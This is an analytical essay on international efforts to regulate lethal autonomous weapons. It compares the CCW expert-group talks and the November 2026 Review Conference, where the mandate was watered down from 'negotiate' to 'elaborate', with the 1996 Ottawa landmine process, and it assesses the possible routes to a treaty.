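According to a SIPRI essay, some states wanted the expert group to finish its work before anyone opened a parallel process. The group by then had a mandate, running until 2026, to formulate elements of an instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. In 2023 the Secretary-General and the ICRC's president had jointly called for a treaty by 2026, but their deadline came without a host or an invitation, unlike the one Canada set in 1996.

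### How alike are the two weapons?

Carpenter cites the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, who tested the comparison more systematically. They compared how the campaigns against autonomous weapons, landmines and blinding lasers framed the problem and won allies, and which institution each used. Their criticism was friendly, as Sauer belongs to a scientists' group within the campaign against autonomous weapons.

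They found that expert reports, lobbying and coalitions won allies much as they had in the landmine campaign, but that the message and the choice of forum transferred badly. "Mines maim civilians" is simple and concrete, while "killer robots" brings to mind science fiction. The claim that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians might also stop being true as the technology improves. When they wrote in 2020, only 30 states backed a ban and no influential government was leading them, so they thought it too early to leave the CCW.

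Rosert and Sauer recommended arguing from human dignity, calling for a duty to keep weapons under human control, and challenging the consensus rule within the CCW, since the convention does not strictly require it. But the states that benefit from the rule would object to changing it. The study covers three campaigns, and its design cannot show which part of a strategy matters most.

The differences between the weapons are of several kinds, and some have changed since 2020.

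Mines had killed or injured hundreds of thousands of people before the Ottawa Process began. The harm from autonomous weapons was largely a prediction, which Horowitz and Macdonald thought would make it hard to build public support. This difference has since narrowed a little. A UN report described autonomous attack drones in Libya, and in 2022 Russia reportedly used the KUB-BLA in Ukraine, a drone that can find a target by itself and explode on impact. But an operator can also steer the KUB-BLA by video link, and the wounds look the same either way, so doctors cannot count injuries from autonomy as they could count those from mines.

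A mine is also an object, whereas autonomy is a way of operating many kinds of weapon. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About Killer Robots*, Douglas (2023) compares autonomy to replacing the soldier and keeping the rifle. Negotiators can exaggerate this contrast, since delegates in 1997 argued at length over which mines counted as antipersonnel, even though everyone recognised the category. The expert group has progressed as far as a working description of weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, but it has not adopted a formal definition.

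Horowitz and Macdonald suspected that military value was the most important difference between mines and autonomous weapons. By the 1990s the major armies had other ways to do most of what mines did, although several of Russia's neighbours have since decided that they need mines. Autonomous weapons could react faster than people and keep working when an enemy cuts the radio link. In 2017 the size of these advantages was uncertain. The use of such weapons in wars since then has probably made governments less willing to give them up, so the comparison with mines has become weaker on this point.

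Finally, the campaign no longer asks for a total ban, as it did in 2014. By 2022, Human Rights Watch was proposing to prohibit systems that lack meaningful human control and systems that target people, and to regulate the rest. This partly solves the problem of definition, and it may attract governments that want to keep autonomous missile defences. But it also gives up some of what made the Mine Ban Treaty effective, because anyone can understand a rule like "never use mines". Rules on how much control an operator must have are closer in form to Amended Protocol II, and they do little good unless the armies that use the weapons accept them.

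### A treaty without the main developers

The strongest case for staying in the CCW rests on that dependence on the users. Bergstrom (2019), in *The United States should drop its opposition to a killer robot treaty*, accepted that campaigners could win a separate treaty against the wishes of the great powers, as they had twice before. She argued that the bans on mines and cluster munitions had value even without the United States, Russia and China, because forces of every size had used those weapons for decades. She expected that only the most advanced militaries would have autonomous weapons for some time. A treaty without those militaries would omit almost every state able to deploy the weapons, and Russia would hardly feel bound by a stigma it had not helped create. Bergstrom preferred a modest CCW protocol, led by the United States as it had led on blinding lasers.

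Brian Cox, a retired US Army lawyer, made a related argument in *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive*, published by the Lieber Institute at West Point. He argued that states had not agreed what an autonomous weapon is or what about it needs regulating. He gave the example of a gun system that shoots down incoming rockets, whose crew can approve each shot, supervise it or let it fire alone, so the same machine falls into three categories. He also thought "meaningful human control" too vague to apply, because the system follows judgements that human engineers have already programmed into it. He wrote that states that negotiated outside the CCW without settling these questions might get a treaty "but not international consensus", and that military powers and their critics can still use the CCW to look for limits that both accept.

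SIPRI adds that the expert group is one of the few forums where major powers still discuss arms control. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the United States argued that year that a treaty would put the countries that comply at a disadvantage. Critics of the mine ban likewise argue that it puts Russia's neighbours at a disadvantage.

Supporters of a separate treaty reply that a treaty's norms also influence states that never sign it. Human Rights Watch noted in 2021 that the United States had carried out only one cluster munition strike since the 2008 treaty. Carpenter wrote that the earlier bans had "dramatically altered" the behaviour of non-signatories. The record on mines supports this claim mainly for governments that had little need of mines.

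The argument that stigma restrains even states outside a treaty is even weaker for autonomous weapons, because stigma depends on outsiders being able to see the offence. A mine in a field is evidence of what an army did, but a drone strike rarely shows whether a person approved the target. Autonomous weapons are also more valuable than mines to the armies that would have to give them up. The critics are right that a treaty Russia and the United States rejected would probably not restrain either of them in a serious war.

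Their conclusion that states should therefore stay in the CCW is less convincing. By the end of 2025 the CCW had not restrained the main developers either, and the American leadership that Bergstrom's plan required had not appeared. The reports from Libya also suggest that she was wrong to expect only the most advanced militaries to have the weapons. The more widely the weapons spread, the more a treaty among willing states could achieve. It would bind its members and, if it covered production and transfers, limit what they supply to others. Campaigners could defend that treaty without promising that it would change how the great powers fight.

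## The 2026 review conference and the choice of forum

The expert group's mandate ran out in 2026, so the CCW's parties had to decide at their Seventh Review Conference, in Geneva in November, whether to negotiate on autonomous weapons, go on discussing them, or stop. Far more states supported a treaty than had backed the landmine campaigners in May 1996, but the conference ended with two more years of work and no commitment to a treaty.

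### The approach to the conference

The expert group had spent three years writing elements of a possible instrument. Its December draft, *Rolling text* (2025), opened with a warning that no part had consensus until the whole text did. A state could therefore reopen any paragraph until then. In a Reuters report carried by the Indian news site ThePrint in March 2026, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said states would realistically miss the UN Secretary-General's 2026 deadline for a binding treaty. Even non-binding elements were proving hard to agree on.

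On Friday 4 September, the final day of the last session, Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported that the two countries' resistance might prevent any agreement. The group nevertheless adopted its report by consensus, and the Dutch foreign minister called it an important step, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Campaigners thought too much had been given up to reach consensus. Still, the 2026 conference had an agreed set of elements to work from, whereas the 2021 conference had opened with no recommendations from the group.

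Two proposals for the next step followed in October. Magnus Løvold describes both in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026), published in his newsletter for Lex International, a group that campaigns for stronger international law. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair one of the conference's main committees, circulated a slower plan, with 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Both proposals used the word "protocol", meaning a binding text.

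Løvold reports that on 29 October the General Assembly's First Committee voted 163 to five, with nine abstentions, for a resolution urging the CCW to "advance to negotiations" on an instrument covering autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against. The resolution did not require the instrument to be binding, and it left the work in the CCW, so a government could vote for it without wanting a treaty or a new forum.

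Other counts showed more clearly how firm the support was. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reported that Stop Killer Robots listed 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. In an August briefing, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted just over 70 that had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. Of these, 66 were parties to the CCW, slightly more than half of its 128 members.

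### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Russia blocked the agenda on the first morning, 16 November, in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). It had delayed the expert group in the same way in March 2022. Once work began, a clear majority backed Schialer's plan, but a dozen states wanted a one-year deadline instead. At mid-week the campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

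The drafting took place behind closed doors. The most detailed account comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, who wants a treaty and thinks the result a failure. He records these versions of the central phrase:

| When | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Schialer's plan, 23 October | Negotiate | A protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate", or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol", or an "instrument or instruments" |
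| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A "protocol", then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | "An instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | "An instrument" |

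By two in the morning, the supporters had already given up the promise of a binding text. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, later confirmed part of this, telling AFP that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and that the parties had settled on "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

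The expert group will do the work in 2027 and 2028. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the parties postponed the choice between a binding protocol and a voluntary framework until the group has finished drafting. A state that dislikes the outcome will therefore have two chances to stop it, when the group adopts a text and when the parties decide its legal force.

The mandate has more substance than the deletions suggest. The phrase "elaborate, by consensus" was already in the 2021 mandate, but there the parties wanted the group to elaborate "possible measures". In 2023 they asked for elements of an instrument, and now they have asked for an instrument. This is progress, though it took five years and the parties have not yet agreed what the instrument should contain.

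The consensus rule also gave the supporters a veto, but they chose not to use it when the decision came at half past three in the morning. According to Løvold, Stop Killer Robots had urged states before the conference to reject any mandate that did not specify an outcome, calling such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources". If any of the seven states had done so, the group's mandate would have lapsed and the CCW would have failed publicly, which is the kind of failure Carpenter thought would help campaigners in 2021. A veto would also have ended the only talks on the subject that include Russia and the United States, and none of the seven was willing to risk that.

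### The reasons states gave

Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons. It also cited its own earlier paper, in which it said the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests and stay within the consensus framework. Its head of delegation reportedly told others that he had no instructions from Moscow allowing him to agree to any negotiations.

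The United States said it preferred voluntary norms to a treaty. But in February 2026 it refused to join a voluntary declaration at an international summit on military AI in Spain, as did China, Israel and Russia, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2026), from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, attributes the great powers' reluctance to military advantage, innovation and status. If that is right, softer wording will not persuade them, because they object to being restricted at all.

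The seven-state group and its allies answered that governments had not written the laws of war with automated targeting decisions in mind. They also argued that the matter was urgent. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

Switzerland defended the result in a foreign ministry release, reproduced in Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, that calls the mandate "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament". The Swiss argued that an immediate treaty mandate was unattainable under the consensus rule. Thöni expected the next two years to establish which weapons humanitarian law already forbids and which others states could regulate. That is close to what treaty supporters want, but the parties had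 just removed "prohibitions and restrictions" from the text, so the mandate does not oblige Russia to discuss the weapons in those terms.

The ICRC regretted that the conference had failed to agree "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument. Three days later its president took the case to the UN Security Council, arguing that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, published *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), in which its chair, Max Tegmark, urged states to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard".

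According to Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, autonomous weapons may help make up for a shortage of frontline soldiers, and an army can afford to lose cheap ones, but the weapons also raise serious humanitarian, legal and ethical concerns.

All the CCW's parties, including those that disagree about a treaty, accepted a set of elements in September, and the draft behind it included a requirement for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Campaigners have not demanded a total ban for years, so the two sides are closer than their slogans suggest. But agreeing on a description of the weapons does little to settle what an army may do with them. On the final night the parties argued over whether to negotiate and whether the result could contain prohibitions, and were far apart on both.

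### November 2026 and May 1996

The 2026 conference produced a weaker outcome than the 1996 one, but it gives treaty supporters less reason to leave the CCW. In 1996, states agreed by consensus on Amended Protocol II. It was weak, but it was finished law, so governments that wanted a ban could conclude that the CCW would go no further. The 2026 conference produced only a timetable, and there will be no final text to reject until 2028. Governments that have asked the CCW for years to start drafting would also have to explain why they were leaving just as it began.

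Many more states wanted to go further this time, but they agree less on what they want. Nearly half of the 51 states taking part in 1996 supported a total ban on mines. In 2026 the campaign's 98 states amounted to about three-quarters of the CCW's membership, if all of them were parties. The 1996 supporters all wanted the same simple prohibition, while the 98 include states that were only open to negotiating, and they have not agreed what a treaty would prohibit.

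On the last day of the 1996 conference, Canada was already offering to host a meeting of pro-ban states that autumn. In the two weeks after the 2026 conference, no government appears to have made a similar offer or begun an effort in the General Assembly. Two weeks is a short time, though, and Canada itself took another five months to invite governments to sign a treaty.

Some of the likely hosts are also committed to the CCW's process. Switzerland and the Netherlands belonged to the core group that ran the Ottawa Process, but a Swiss diplomat presided over the 2026 review conference, a Dutch diplomat had chaired the expert group, and both governments presented the results as progress. Four other members of the Ottawa core group, Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Mexico, are more plausible organisers because they were among the seven states that proposed negotiations. In September six governments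 co-sponsored a forum in New York on a treaty, with the ICRC and the Future of Life Institute among the partners. Ministers there called for negotiations to begin in the CCW, which suggests that the sponsors can convene the willing states but had not yet planned to hold negotiations elsewhere.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons are further ahead on drafting than supporters of a mine ban were in May 1996. No government had circulated a draft ban by then, and Austria sent out the first only in November. The ICRC (2026) wrote in August that "a detailed draft framework already exists" for autonomous weapons, and cited the landmine treaty as evidence that states can ban a weapon. The framework is not yet a treaty, and the expert group wrote its elements so that Russia and the United States could accept them. A group of willing states would probably want to restore some of what those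 two took out, but it would start with agreed language on what the weapons are, which took the CCW years to write.

### The routes from here

**The CCW until 2028.** Every party can take part, including the states that are developing the weapons, and every party can block a decision. The CCW can still make law this way. Its most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003. Treaty supporters have not used Article 8 of the convention, which lets any party propose a new protocol and requires the UN Secretary-General to call a conference on it if a majority of the parties agree. A majority of the 128 parties is 65, and 66 had declared themselves ready to negotiate by August, though that did not commit them to supporting such a conference. The conference would in practice still adopt a protocol by consensus, so Russia and the United States could block it, but they might have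 to reject a complete text in public.

This route would most likely produce a voluntary document or a protocol that mostly restates existing law. Either would have some value if the major military powers followed it, but it would also be the kind of weak agreement campaigners have warned against.

In an independent process, the organising governments would write the rules, as they did for mines and cluster munitions. They could again allow decisions by a two-thirds vote and restrict voting to states that endorse the aim in advance. The seven-state group is the natural starting point. Norway, which also asked for a strong mandate, ran the cluster munitions process. Russia, the United States and Israel would almost certainly stay away.

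Elizabeth Minor, a researcher who has worked with the campaign, argued before the conference that enough states agreed to negotiate a treaty and that it would protect civilians even if some states never joined. Minor (2025), in *Code and Conflict*, also warned that supporters still had policy questions to settle, and urged them to bring in states with a military interest in the weapons. Including those states matters more here than it did for mines, because a treaty among states with no autonomous weapons and no plans to buy any would change very little. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who had compared the two campaigns in 2017, similarly warned after the summit in Spain that negotiations risked becoming "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities".

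The UN General Assembly can open negotiations on autonomous weapons by a vote, and no member has a veto. All 193 UN members could attend, including those outside the CCW, and the conference could adopt a treaty by vote, as the conference on nuclear weapons did in 2017. The treaty would then have the UN legitimacy that critics say a separate treaty would lack. However, the organisers would have less control over who took part. The Ottawa organisers could keep opponents from voting, but the United States and Russia could join a General Assembly conference and press for exceptions, or stay away as the nuclear powers did in 2017.

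The October vote suggests that a majority is available, but supporters would need to find out how many of the 163 would vote to take the subject away from the CCW. Many could reasonably argue that the CCW should have its two years first. The First Committee normally meets in October and early November, so the next regular chance to pass a resolution is in autumn 2027, halfway through the CCW's new mandate. By then António Guterres, the Secretary-General who set the 2026 deadline, will have left office.
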